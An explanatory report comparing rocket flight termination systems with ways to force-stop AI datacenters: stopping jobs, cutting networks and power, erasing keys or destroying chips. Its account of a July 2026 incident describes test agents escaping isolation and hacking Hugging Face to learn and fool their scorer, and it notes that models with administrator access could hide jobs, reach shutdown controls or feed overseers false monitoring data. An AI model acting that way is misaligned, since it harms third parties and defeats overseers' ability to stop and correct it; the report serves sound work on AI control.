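# Physical shutdown and destruct systems for AI datacenters, and the lessons of rocket range safety

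## What range safety does, and what would have to be stopped in an AI datacenter

Range safety protects the public from rockets and missiles in flight. Rockets that launch from the United States carry equipment used only to end the flight, and the official who can trigger it usually works for the government rather than the company that built the rocket. In the summer of 2026, US legislators and AI companies took up a related problem, which was how to reliably stop the machines that train and run the most advanced AI models, even if people on the site or the software itself resist. Very little published work compares the two fields, so most parallels between them are inferences.

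### A rocket off course

Suppose a rocket leaves its planned path a minute after liftoff. Before the launch, the range (the organisation that runs the launch area) drew lines on a map that the wreckage must not cross. Ground tracking and telemetry (status data that the rocket radios down) continuously show the safety officer where on the map the rocket would land if its engines quit at that instant. When that point heads for a line, the officer sends a coded radio command, and the flight termination system (FTS) on board stops the engines or breaks the rocket up. The FTS, tracking and telemetry together make up the flight safety system.

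The range safety officer has to act early, because a rocket keeps flying after its engines stop. Cutting the thrust keeps the landing point from moving further but does not move it back.

The US Army had this problem at White Sands, New Mexico, where it fired captured German V-2 rockets after the Second World War. The rockets had a radio fuel cut-off that could slow a stray missile and shorten its range, according to White Sands Missile Range Museum's *The V-2 Program* (2020). The cut-off ended an erratic flight after 19 seconds in April 1946. But it had little or no effect on 29 May 1947, when a faulty gyroscope turned a V-2 south at high altitude, apparently when the engine had nearly burned out. The rocket came down outside Ciudad Juárez in Mexico, narrowly missing a store of mining explosives. Nobody was hurt. The Army suspended firings until it had a better system.

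Herbert Karsch, the subject of Time's *Safety Man*, had that job. He put two observers behind telescopes, each looking through a screen marked with curved lines. A rocket that crossed a line was probably heading out of bounds. Karsch later got an "impact predictor", an analogue computer that calculated during the flight where the rocket would land.

The people who know a rocket best also have the most to lose by ending its flight, while the people underneath bear the risk. Accounts of the Juárez flight illustrate this conflict, though they disagree. Steinhoff (1971), one of the German engineers at White Sands, recalled deliberately letting the fuel burn, reasoning that this might spare a city block, if not a house. On another flight, Steinhoff told a Navy crewman to keep his hands off the cut-off while a V-2 went past some 150 feet away. According to *The Hermes II Incident*, a White Eagle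 Aerospace company blog post without references, a project scientist physically held back the safety officer in 1947. That is hard to reconcile with the museum's account, in which the cut-off came too late to matter.

Steinhoff may have been right both times, but nobody in Juárez had a say in whether to trust an engineer's judgement, and he would have looked just as confident if he had guessed wrong. That is why the officer comes from outside the project. NASA states that public safety is a launch range's "primary mandate", and an official with that mandate does not have to weigh safety against a payload.

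### What is in an AI datacenter

An AI datacenter is a large building full of chips that use a great deal of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. The most important chips are accelerators, such as datacenter GPUs, which are designed for AI computation. Several accelerators share a server, and servers stack into racks the size of a wardrobe. A fast internal network joins the racks so that thousands of accelerators can work on one problem, and a separate connection links the building to the outside world. Pumps and chillers remove the heat. If they fail, a busy rack overheats within minutes, and its built-in protection slows the chips or switches them off. Frontier AI compute means the large groups of accelerators that train or run the most advanced models. A single site can hold tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

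Power usually arrives from the grid through the site's own substation, though some newer sites generate much of their own. If the supply fails, batteries carry the load for seconds or minutes until generators start, and the generators run for as long as they have fuel. Not every site backs up all its accelerators this way. Where a site does, its designers have spent money to make the datacenter fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault. Someone who wants to force a stop would instead prefer fail-safe hardware, which stops when it loses power, a signal or a part.

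The models a datacenter runs are stored as numbers called weights, which anyone with access can copy like any other file. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Shutting down or even destroying a datacenter therefore does not affect copies held elsewhere, although those copies still need accelerators to run on.

The effect of a stop also depends on what the accelerators are doing. Training is a single job in which thousands of accelerators adjust the same weights in step for weeks or months. Engineers save snapshots, called checkpoints, at intervals. Cutting the power halts the run at once and loses the work done since the last checkpoint. When a finished model is running, each copy needs only a small group of accelerators. A company may keep thousands of copies busy in many buildings, answering questions or acting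 as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Switching off one building leaves the copies in the others running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says there is "no single plug to pull". Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, involves both training and running the model, because the model has to take actions before the training has anything to score.

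### When someone might want a forced stop

For AI hardware, termination means any deliberate forced stop, reversible or not. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that it can range from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a whole datacenter, that broader stops do more collateral damage, and that different incidents call for different switches. Which switch is suitable depends in large part on who is still willing to trigger a stop.

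When a model acts outside its operator's control, the operator wants to stop it as much as anyone does. The hard parts are noticing the problem, finding every machine involved, and keeping the model from interfering with the shutdown controls. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require using several broad switches at once, and more coordination between the organisations that own them.

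When an intruder misuses the hardware or the model, for example with stolen passwords, the operator will also cooperate in stopping them. It is often enough to block the accounts or network addresses, or to disconnect the chips the intruder is using. Turning off the whole building would mostly hurt other customers.

After a theft or a seizure of the site, the people with access to the switches want the hardware to work, and they can undo any stop that is easy to undo. The case for destruct, meaning termination that leaves the hardware permanently unusable, is therefore strongest here. A usage licence might also help. This is a signed, expiring permission that a chip needs in order to compute, so stolen accelerators would stop working once it expired. Axios traces a proposal of this sort to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in 2024. Neither measure recovers weights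 that the thieves have already copied out.

In the remaining situation, the operator refuses a lawful order to shut down. Even excellent shutdown tools don't help if the operator won't use them. The outcome then depends on whether the termination authority, the person or body entitled to order a termination, has its own means of carrying it out. A bill in the US House would rely on fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the Office of Ted Lieu. A range safety officer doesn't need to rely on fines, because the officer holds the transmitter that sends the termination command.

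### The break-in of July 2026

The bill came after one of these situations had become a practical problem. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of them impossible to solve as intended. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and the internet. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators, from the AI evaluation group METR and the research group Redwood Research, concluded that the main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked in order to fool it.

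METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's account of its own response, so the account of how the agents were stopped comes largely from the company. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside the research network on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, the company took the affected internal service offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July. By 11 July, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They went from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

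Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer asking about its own data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests, and on 20 July it became clear that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, one of the main findings was that OpenAI took about a week to learn this.

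The tests were stopped quickly, but stopping the models took longer. Staff reported all workloads of the model family behind the attack shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving a little traffic. A company can overlook a copy of its own model on its own machines, and an outside authority with a list of buildings will not find it easier to locate every copy.

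A safety officer at White Sands had seconds to decide, whereas OpenAI owned the machines and had three weeks between the June alert and the July one to decide whether to stop the run. The run continued because the people in charge of the response did not understand what they were seeing. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so they could have reached any shutdown control on that cluster.

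OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and describes a new rule for the most severe alerts. Responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The stated end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. The rule changes the default, since on 27 June the run continued for lack of a reason to stop it. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate should be given less weight because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

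OpenAI lists stopping jobs, revoking credentials, blocking network access, rebuilding servers and locking up weights as its measures. The incident is strong evidence for the need to be able to stop AI systems quickly, but much weaker evidence that anyone needs to cut the power to a datacenter, let alone destroy one.

### Two errors, and two kinds of stop

A termination system can fail by not acting when it is needed, which is a missed stop, or by acting when it should not, which is a false trigger. The Juárez rocket was a missed stop. In the OpenAI case, nobody gave the order in June, so the failure was in the decision, not the equipment, but the effect on Hugging Face was the same.

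Rocket Lab's first flight, from New Zealand in May 2017, ended because of a clear false trigger. Four minutes in, at an altitude of 224 km, ground equipment briefly lost contact with the rocket, and safety officials ended the flight as their procedures required. SpaceNews reported that Rocket Lab's telemetry showed the rocket on course. A contractor had set up the ground equipment incorrectly. Peter Beck, the chief executive, blamed "an incorrect tick box" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017). That setting was a single point of failure, meaning one part whose failure alone causes a missed stop or a false trigger.

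Automating the decision does not remove the problem. Some rockets carry an autonomous flight termination system (AFTS), whose onboard computer triggers termination according to rules that engineers load before launch. In March 2026, a Japanese Kairos rocket carrying five satellites ended its own flight about 70 seconds after liftoff. At a press conference after the failure, the company, Space One, gave an early judgement that the rocket and its path had been fine and that the safety system may have been at fault, according to Adnkronos' *Kairos No. 3 Rocket Launch Ends in Failure* (2026). GMA News reported the same suspicion.

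It makes little difference to a rocket's owner whether termination stops the vehicle or destroys it. Officials ended the 2017 flight only by cutting power to the engines, as the New Zealand Herald noted, and the rocket still broke apart as it fell back into the atmosphere. A datacenter is different because its accelerators can be switched off and run again the next day. A false trigger of a reversible stop wastes hours of computing and angers some customers. A false trigger of a destruct system at a site with 100,000 accelerators would cost billions of dollars, since each sells for tens of thousands, and replacements could take months or longer to arrive.

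Explosive charges on rockets can go off by accident. In June 1951, a charge meant to break up a V-2 late in its descent exploded when the rocket had risen perhaps six inches at White Sands. The White Sands Missile Range Museum attributes this to a short circuit. To prevent such accidents, rockets use a safe-and-arm device, a barrier that keeps a destruct charge from firing until someone deliberately arms it. On a rocket, the barrier has to hold during preparation and a flight lasting minutes, but a destruct system in a datacenter would sit beside working machines and the people who maintain them for years.

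## How a rocket's termination system is built

A termination command starts at a switch on the ground and ends at an explosive charge or an engine valve on the rocket. The equipment in between does almost nothing on a normal flight, but it must work if someone sends the command. The US design rules for that equipment are public and detailed.

### From the switch to the charge

The Space Shuttle lifted off with two solid-fuel boosters attached to a large external tank. Solid propellant keeps burning until it runs out, so the way to end the thrust early is to break open the motor's casing, which releases the pressure inside. Each booster therefore carried its own FTS. The tank also had one, according to *Shuttle Range Safety System* (Roberts, 1989), a newsgroup post that copies a 1988 NASA reference text.

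On the ground, cables, software and other equipment link the safety officer's switch to a transmitter and its antenna. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States. Its older launch rules also counted power, communications and air conditioning as parts of this command system, since the transmitter depends on them. The rules called for a second transmitter that would take over automatically if the first weakened or drifted off frequency. They also required the chance of sending an unwanted command during a flight to be below one in ten million.

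The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (RCC 319-25, 2025), which US test ranges share, requires the signal to reach the rocket with about sixteen times the power the receiver needs. This margin must hold for 95% of the directions around the vehicle, because a tumbling rocket may have almost any side facing the transmitter.

Two antennas on each Shuttle booster picked up the signal and fed it to two receiver-decoders. A receiver-decoder tunes to the range's transmission and checks it for a valid coded command. If it finds one, it passes the command to the electronics that control the charge.

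The word "arm" refers to two separate steps. The first took place on the launch pad about five minutes before the boosters lit, when a ground command armed the safe-and-arm device, clearing the path to the charge. The second would take place in flight, only if the safety officer decided to destroy the booster. According to NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems*, the normal procedure was to send an "arm" command several times, pause for one second, and then send a "fire" command several times or until it worked. The fire command released stored electrical energy, which set off a detonator. The detonation travelled through the safe-and-arm device to a charge that cut open the motor casing.

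RCC 319-25 still requires the receiving equipment to process a valid arm command before it accepts a terminate command, so one stray or mistaken signal should not be enough to end a flight. On a rocket with liquid-fuelled engines, the safety officer must also be able to shut them down before destroying the vehicle.

The two halves of the Shuttle system were not completely separate. Each booster had two receiver-decoders but only one safe-and-arm device and one distributor, a box that connects the parts of the system. NASA listed the safe-and-arm device and the distributor as exceptions to its practice of keeping redundant equipment apart. One box can hold two independent circuits, but a fire or a strong impact could disable both.

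### Which rules apply

In RCC 319-25, published in June 2025, the plain text lists the results a termination system must achieve, and boxes below it describe solutions that have worked before. Builders must use these solutions unless the range's safety office approves an alternative.

For commercial launches, the FAA had a similar list in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Appendix D to Part 417* (2008), which is no longer in force. The FAA's *Legacy Regulations* gave 10 March 2026 as the date for removing Part 417 from the federal rulebook, and the last licences under the old rules expired by 9 March. The old rules had overlapped with the new ones, called Part 450, for five years. According to the FAA, Blue Origin's New Shepard was among the rockets that moved to Part 450 by the deadline.

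Part 450 is much less specific about hardware. Its current text, in the eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, sorts flights by the average number of people outside the controlled area that a foreseeable failure would kill or injure if it happened. Above 0.01 casualties, an operator that relies on ending the flight early needs a "highly reliable" flight safety system, with a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a less demanding standard applies. It would make sense to grade datacenters by potential harm too, although the harm a model might do is much harder to estimate than the harm from falling debris.

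Designers of compliant systems still need RCC 319 for the details. The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft guide to the less demanding standard, calls for applicants to add details on component design and testing similar to those in RCC 319. An Aerospace Rulemaking Committee that advises the FAA has recommended clearer procedures for using the Range Commanders Council's documents under the stricter standard. Appendix D is no longer legally binding, but most of its design rules still appear in RCC 319-25.

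### Redundancy in both directions

An FTS must have no single point of failure that would stop it from working. The rule on accidental triggering is weaker. In RCC 319-25 it covers only a false trigger that "creates an unacceptable safety risk", and in Appendix D only one that "would endanger the public". If a single fault could destroy the rocket without hurting anyone, the launch company may formally accept that risk to its mission.

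A company may risk its own rocket but not the people underneath it. An equivalent rule for AI would be harder to write, because a false trigger at a datacenter also affects customers who never agreed to the risk.

A termination system usually has two sets of equipment, called strings, so that if one fails, the other can still end the flight. Designers must separate the strings structurally, electrically and mechanically. Each string has its own cables and connectors, and the two should be as far apart as possible, for example on opposite sides of the rocket. Where they can, designers also mount matching parts in different orientations, so that a jolt that breaks one hits the other from a different angle. Passive parts such as antennas don't have to be duplicated, and ranges can make exceptions for small vehicles with little room.

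By this standard, two shutdown controllers in the same datacenter rack would not count as redundant, because a fire, a burst cooling pipe or one person with a key to the rack could disable both.

Each string also needs its own power source, independent of the rest of the rocket. A fuse normally protects equipment by disconnecting it when too much current flows, but in an FTS this could prevent the system from ending the flight just as the rocket is failing. The Range Commanders Council therefore bans fuses and similar devices that would disable the system in the abnormal conditions of an errant flight. A component that fails its self-test must report the error and stay on.

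These rules make the termination system fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault even if doing so damages it. Some rockets use a fail-safe design for parts of the system, in which losing power or the command signal triggers termination. Datacenter equipment has many protective cut-outs, and designers of a datacenter termination system would have to decide which to leave out of the shutdown path.

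### Working while the rocket falls apart

The flight termination system (FTS) has to work when other systems on the rocket have failed. Designers may connect it to those systems only where necessary, such as for arming, sending telemetry or shutting down engines. Range safety officials must approve any other shared part, and the launch company must show that sharing it does not make the FTS less reliable.

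The FTS may close the same engine valves that the rocket uses for normal flight, which saves weight and parts. But the circuits that operate the valves for termination must be electrically isolated from the normal flight circuits, so that a fault in the rocket's own controls does not spread to the FTS. When shutting the valves is the main way of ending the flight, there must be at least two, each able to stop the thrust by itself. A datacenter's termination system could likewise share a circuit breaker with the building's normal controls, as long as a failure in those controls could not keep the breaker closed.

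An FTS must also survive the vehicle's break-up long enough to trigger termination. A stage or booster that could reach a protected area, but has no complete command system of its own, must carry a device that detects a break-up or early separation and triggers termination automatically. If that device is electrical, its power source must be on the same stage, because a cable to another stage would snap when the stages separated.

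The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. Both boosters flew out of the fireball, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the Air Force range safety officer destroyed them 110 seconds after launch. The termination systems in both boosters had evidently survived the breakup, and they still responded to commands 37 seconds later.

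NASA later counted more than 70 Shuttle flights without a failure of the boosters' termination systems, but the systems were needed only on Challenger. The other flights are good evidence that the systems did not go off by accident, but much weaker evidence that they would have worked if needed.

### Testing something that should never be used

Because real use is so rare, confidence in an FTS comes mainly from testing. Engineers expose components to conditions harsher than any they expect in flight. Electronic parts generally have to work from −34°C to 71°C, or over a wider range if the forecast conditions are more extreme. When a rocket has flown fewer than three times, engineers add a further margin to their temperature, vibration and shock forecasts in case the forecasts are wrong. Components must also withstand at least five times as many operations as the builder expects in tests, checks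 and flight combined, so that testing does not wear them out.

The Range Commanders Council also requires a test of the whole path. Valves that can open and close repeatedly must work during this test while installed exactly as they will be for flight, and the crew can then fly with the same valves.

Firing an explosive charge destroys it, so manufacturers test samples from each production batch instead of the charges that will fly. On the Shuttle, engineers checked the installed electronics and cables as far as the initiator, the part that starts the explosion. They also confirmed after installation that the safe-and-arm device worked.

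A datacenter would face the same difference between reversible stops and destruct systems. An operator can open a circuit breaker in a drill, close it again and know that this particular breaker works. A device that ruins chips can be tested only on other chips, so confidence in the installed devices would depend on those tests and on evidence that the installed devices match the ones tested.

The rules for rockets strictly limit changes to parts. A replacement from a second manufacturer must pass the same qualification tests as the original. If production of a component stops for more than three years (normally one year for batteries) or moves to another site, the component must qualify again. Builders cannot modify an approved flight termination system unless every range that uses it agrees.

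Datacenter operators often replace servers, network equipment and software. If a similar rule covered everything on the shutdown path, they would want a short, simple path with as few connections as possible to equipment that changes frequently.

Tests before launch cannot rule out a fault that develops later, so the FTS also transmits data on its condition during the flight. The telemetry includes the strength of the command signal, the voltage, current and temperature of the batteries, and whether each safe-and-arm device is safe or armed. Readings that can change continuously, such as battery voltage, arrive at least 100 times a second. The safety team can see whether it can still end the flight, which matters a great deal when deciding how long to let a doubtful flight continue.

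### What the action has to achieve

RCC 319-25 defines flight termination mainly by its results. Every engine or motor that could reach a protected area, including any that has broken loose, must lose its ability to propel the vehicle. The debris must not endanger a protected area even in the worst expected wind, and termination should keep the wreckage in a small area without pushing it far off its path. Terminating one stage must not interfere with terminating another. Termination must be irrevocable once it begins.

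The termination system must also be quick. Most ranges accept a delay of up to a quarter of a second between the command and the action. The rocket keeps moving during that delay and the seconds that tracking and human reactions take, so ranges have to allow for all these delays when they limit where it may fly. A slower system can therefore mean fewer permitted routes.

The destruct charge must break the rocket apart without detonating the propellant. In a detonation, a shock wave travels through the material faster than sound, causing a blast far more violent than a fire. Liquid propellant should spill and disperse, and toxic propellant should ideally start to burn. Solid propellant should break into pieces too small to cause a dangerous blast if they explode on the ground.

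Explosives are only one way to get these results. The Range Commanders Council accepts an engine shutdown, a parachute or both in place of rupturing the propellant tanks if the risk from an intact impact is acceptable. Whether shutdown alone is enough depends on the range and the vehicle. Officials ended Rocket Lab's 2017 flight by shutdown alone. For aircraft and similar vehicles, the standard suggests that moving the control surfaces to make the vehicle fall out of controlled flight may be preferable to explosives.

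Russia has traditionally relied on engine shutdown. When a rocket goes out of control, ground controllers or the onboard computer stop the engines, and the rocket falls in one piece. It may still be carrying most of its propellant and explode on impact. Russian planners did not consider destruct charges necessary because the launch sites are far from large populations. American termination systems usually break the rocket up in the air so that a full load of propellant doesn't land in one place. Geography explains part of the difference, since the US standard also allows shutdown alone when an intact crash would be safe enough.

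A rocket can still fall on people after its engines are shut off, but a datacenter stops computing once its power is cut. If the only aim is to stop the machines, the reasoning behind the rocket rules therefore supports shutdown, and the case for destruct must be based on the risk of theft or seizure.

The word "irrevocable" is also harder to apply to a datacenter. It could mean that nobody can cancel a stop once it has begun, or that nobody can ever run the hardware again. The distinction matters little for a rocket, which is normally lost anyway if its engines stop on the way up. A datacenter shutdown could be irrevocable in only the first sense, so that people on the site could not interrupt it but the termination authority could allow a restart after an investigation.

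### No start without a working stop

An FTS is useless if the rocket launches with it switched off, so the rules require the launch crew to arm it and turn on all its electronics before arming the circuits that ignite the engines. The Shuttle followed this order, with ground commands arming the boosters' safe-and-arm devices minutes before ignition.

Some rockets start their engines only after they are moving, for instance after an aircraft drops them. Because nobody is beside the rocket to check it at that point, these vehicles need an interlock that prevents ignition unless the arming devices on both strings are armed.

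RCC 319-25 allows an exception for vehicles that ignite their engines before they move. They may arm the FTS after they start moving, but only if the mission cannot be carried out any other way and no single failure can prevent either string from arming. Part 450 leaves more of the method to the operator, but it requires confirmation that every safety-critical system is ready before a flight starts.

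An FTS is deliberately hard to disarm in flight. Automatic disarming must depend on at least two different conditions, such as altitude and time since launch. These conditions must ensure that the stage has reached orbit or can no longer reach a populated or other protected area.

If a rocket's termination system is broken, an interlock delays the launch so that the fault doesn't endanger the public. The delay costs the launch company money, which gives it a strong reason to keep the system working. Without an interlock, the company could save time by flying with a faulty system, and other people would bear most of the risk.

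For a datacenter, "no start without a working stop" would mean that the accelerators could not begin a large job until the termination system had passed a test. This requirement is inferred from the rocket rules. The power controls could enforce it by keeping the racks off until both strings reported ready. If the chips needed a usage licence, the issuer could withhold it until the site had passed. A check in the job-scheduling software would be the cheapest option and probably the weakest, because an intruder or a model with administrator access might be able to change it.

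The test would have to show that the machines stop, not just that a controller is switched on. When OpenAI shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack, it at first missed one running checkpoint. A drill that required staff to stop every copy might have exposed that gap earlier, provided they also searched for copies missing from their records.

A rocket launches once, whereas a datacenter starts new jobs all day and may run for years. A single test of its termination system would be weak evidence that the system still works months later. The operator would have to repeat the test, perhaps before each large training run and at fixed intervals for machines that serve users continuously. The rule would also have to define what counts as a start, because if it covered only new training runs, a model already running could continue for months with a broken termination system.

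A rocket can wait on the ground if one string fails before launch, but a datacenter that applied the same rule continuously would have to stop all its work whenever technicians serviced one of its two strings. The operator could install a third string to cover maintenance, or the rules could allow short periods with only one working string, when a single fault could prevent a shutdown.

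## Ways to stop an AI datacenter, from cutting power to destroying chips

A rocket's designers know before launch which valves the termination system will shut or which casing it will cut. An AI datacenter has many more places where someone could force a stop. A command could end one program, disconnect the building from the internet, cut its electricity, make its stored models unreadable or ruin its chips. The mildest of these actions cost little, but an uncooperative operator can easily undo them.

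### Choosing among the switches

In a November 2026 guide for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches into intervention levels, from the chips and buildings up to the software and communications networks through which a model acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and may not be the developer or owner of the technology. At the network level, for example, an operator can block one address or cut the connections between many.

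Before ordering a stop, an authority would need to know where the incident is coming from, which action would end it with the least disruption, who controls that action, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. A range safety officer has these answers before liftoff, because there is one rocket and one command, and telemetry shows whether the engines have stopped. Someone trying to stop an AI system may have to find the answers during the incident, unless there is an up-to-date list of sites, switches and contacts.

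*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, lists the possible responses in order of escalation. The first is monitoring. Next, the company running the model revokes credentials or disconnects the system from the network, then shuts down the model. After that, the datacenter's operator shuts down the building. If companies don't act, authorities can try to force a disconnection from the internet and then from the electricity grid. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly response.

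Several steps could fail together. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI system might deceive the people who would order a shutdown, or feed them false monitoring data so that nobody sees a reason to act.

Their series of escalating steps ends with cutting grid power. The table below adds erasing keys and ruining hardware. Its times are rough estimates that assume the site's staff cooperate.

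| Action | What it stops | Time needed | What survives | Can anyone undo it? | What else it harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping jobs | Selected programs | Seconds to minutes | Weights, hardware, records | Yes, by restarting the job | Users of those programs |
| Cutting the outside network | Contact with the outside world | Seconds, if one party controls every link | Everything, and computing continues | Yes | All the site's customers |
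| Opening the power feeds | All computing beyond the open breakers | Under a second near the racks, up to days at the grid | Stored weights, hardware | Yes, usually within hours | Other customers, unsaved work |
| Erasing keys | Later use of the encrypted weights | Seconds | Hardware, and weights already loaded into memory | Only with a spare key | The model's owner, investigators |
| Permanently disabling chips | Those chips | Seconds, while they have power | Stored weights, the building | No | The chips' owner and all their users |
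| Physically destroying chips | Those chips | Seconds to days, depending on the method | Possibly the stored weights | No | As above, plus people nearby |

### Stopping jobs

A program called a scheduler assigns work to the accelerators. An operator can use it to end a training run or shut down every listed copy of a model while other work in the building continues. The weights and records remain available to investigators, and restarting the job reverses the stop. A mistaken stop does little harm, so staff can act on weak evidence.

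The proposed US kill switch appears to work mainly at this level. According to the German broadcaster DW, a company would shut down a rogue agent by disabling or throttling technical processes, without a physical switch.

This method is weak because the command goes through software on the machines it is meant to stop. A model with administrator access, like the agents in the July 2026 break-in, might be able to hide a job or restart it. The operator also has to know which jobs to stop.

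### Cutting the network

Disconnecting a building from the internet keeps a model inside from attacking other companies' computers and keeps anyone from copying the weights out over the network. The operator can do this without knowing which job is responsible. If OpenAI had cut the outside connection on 11 July, it would probably have interrupted the attack on Hugging Face more than a week before anyone knew whose agents were behind it.

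But the accelerators keep computing. A training run that needs nothing from outside can continue for weeks, and any agents in the building can still attack other machines there.

A large site usually has several fibre routes from different carriers, and missing one may be enough to let a model or an intruder get out. A cooperative operator can shut off all of them at its own routers. If the operator doesn't cooperate, authorities would have to reach many private companies, as Colgan and colleagues note. Staff who normally manage the site over the internet would also need another means of access, or they would be unable to monitor the machines they were trying to control.

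Another option is to cut the internal network between racks. This quickly halts a large training run, because its accelerators constantly exchange results, but finished models can keep answering questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes limiting the network permanently. Chips would be divided into groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links to everything outside it. The slow links could carry text but not enough data for efficient large-scale training.

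One version uses networking equipment with a physical switch between low and normal speed. Inspectors could check this without learning what the chips were computing. Scher and Thiergart designed it for verifying treaties, but an operator could presumably use it in an emergency to stop training without cutting off every customer. It would do little against a dangerous model that was already trained.

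### Where to cut the power

Electricity flows from the site's substation through a transfer switch, which selects the grid or the generators, and then through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which contains the batteries, to the racks. Opening a breaker stops only the equipment that has no other source of power downstream of the breaker.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes three UPS designs in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Some sites have central units of 2 to 5 MW, while others have small units of 3 to 4 kW in the racks. A third design uses a spinning flywheel to carry the load while a clutch connects a diesel engine. Where the batteries are inside the racks, even cutting the cable to a rack won't stop its servers immediately.

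Suppose a site draws 200 MW and has enough battery power for five minutes and generator fuel for two days at full load. The batteries hold about 17 MWh (200 MW × 5/60 hours), and the generators can supply 9,600 MWh (200 MW × 48 hours). If someone disconnects the site from the grid and does nothing else, the accelerators can keep running for two days.

An operator could hold out longer by switching off nine-tenths of the load and running the remaining 20 MW for about 20 days. That would cripple a large training run, but 20 MW could still power many copies of a finished model.

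Fuel deliveries would keep the site running longer. A large diesel generator produces roughly 4 kWh of electricity per litre, so generating 9,600 MWh takes about 2.4 million litres, or some 70 road tankers. To stay at full power after the first two days, the site would need about 35 tankers a day, which police could stop at the gate. An authority that controls only the grid connection and the road can therefore shut the site down eventually, but not fast enough in an emergency.

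The same site would lose power after five minutes if someone cut the grid and prevented the generators from starting. Opening breakers between the batteries and the servers would shut it down almost immediately. Five minutes could matter, because a 100-gigabit-per-second link can copy a terabyte of weights in about 80 seconds. A termination system should therefore cut the outside network before the power, or at the same time.

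One of Scher and Thiergart's options for emergency chip shutdown is to unplug a whole datacenter from both its primary and its backup power. Another is to unplug only particular chips or servers, which leaves the rest of the site running but requires knowing which ones to unplug and being able to reach them.

Redundant power makes a datacenter harder to shut down. Many racks have two power paths so that the servers keep running if either fails, and a shutdown has to cut both. The closest electrical equivalent to a rocket's paired engine valves would be two breakers in series on every path, so that either could cut that path if the other stuck.

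Some sites don't depend on the grid. According to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants in US* (2026), gas plants serving US datacenters directly had 4.9 GW of capacity in operation and 15.8 GW under construction. Plans announced by October 2026 totalled over 115 GW, though most of those plants may never be built. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) notes that Amazon is developing a 7.6 GW off-grid site in West Texas. Microsoft and Chevron are developing one of about 2 GW some 30 miles away.

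A grid operator cannot cut power to an off-grid datacenter. If the site runs on gas turbines, closing the gas supply could stop them unless they can burn stored fuel, but the order would have to go to a pipeline company or the plant itself. If many off-grid projects go ahead, a shutdown plan based on the public grid will cover a shrinking share of AI computing.

Existing emergency measures for electricity shortages do not stop datacenters either. Fortune (2026) reported that during a winter storm in early 2026, the US energy secretary authorised Duke Energy and grid operators in the mid-Atlantic and Texas to tell large users to turn on their backup generators. A similar order in July allowed datacenters with backup generation to be curtailed as a last resort. According to S&P Global, the grid operator's warning required large users to be ready to switch within 15 minutes. These orders free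 up electricity for homes by moving datacenters to backup power, so the computing can continue.

### Two datacenter disconnections in Virginia

Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which backup power kept datacenters running after they lost their grid supply, probably those of July 2024 and July 2026 in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest concentrations of datacenters. A similar event there in February 2025 involved about 1,500 MW.

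On the evening of 10 July 2024, a piece of lightning protection failed on a 230 kV transmission line. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared from the grid, all of it from datacenters (60 of them, according to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center).

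NERC found that the datacenters' own controls, not the utility, had disconnected them from the grid and moved them to backup power. Some of these controls count voltage disturbances and typically switch the datacenter to backup after three within a minute. The datacenter then stays on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW of load dropped off the grid at the third disturbance and did not return for hours.

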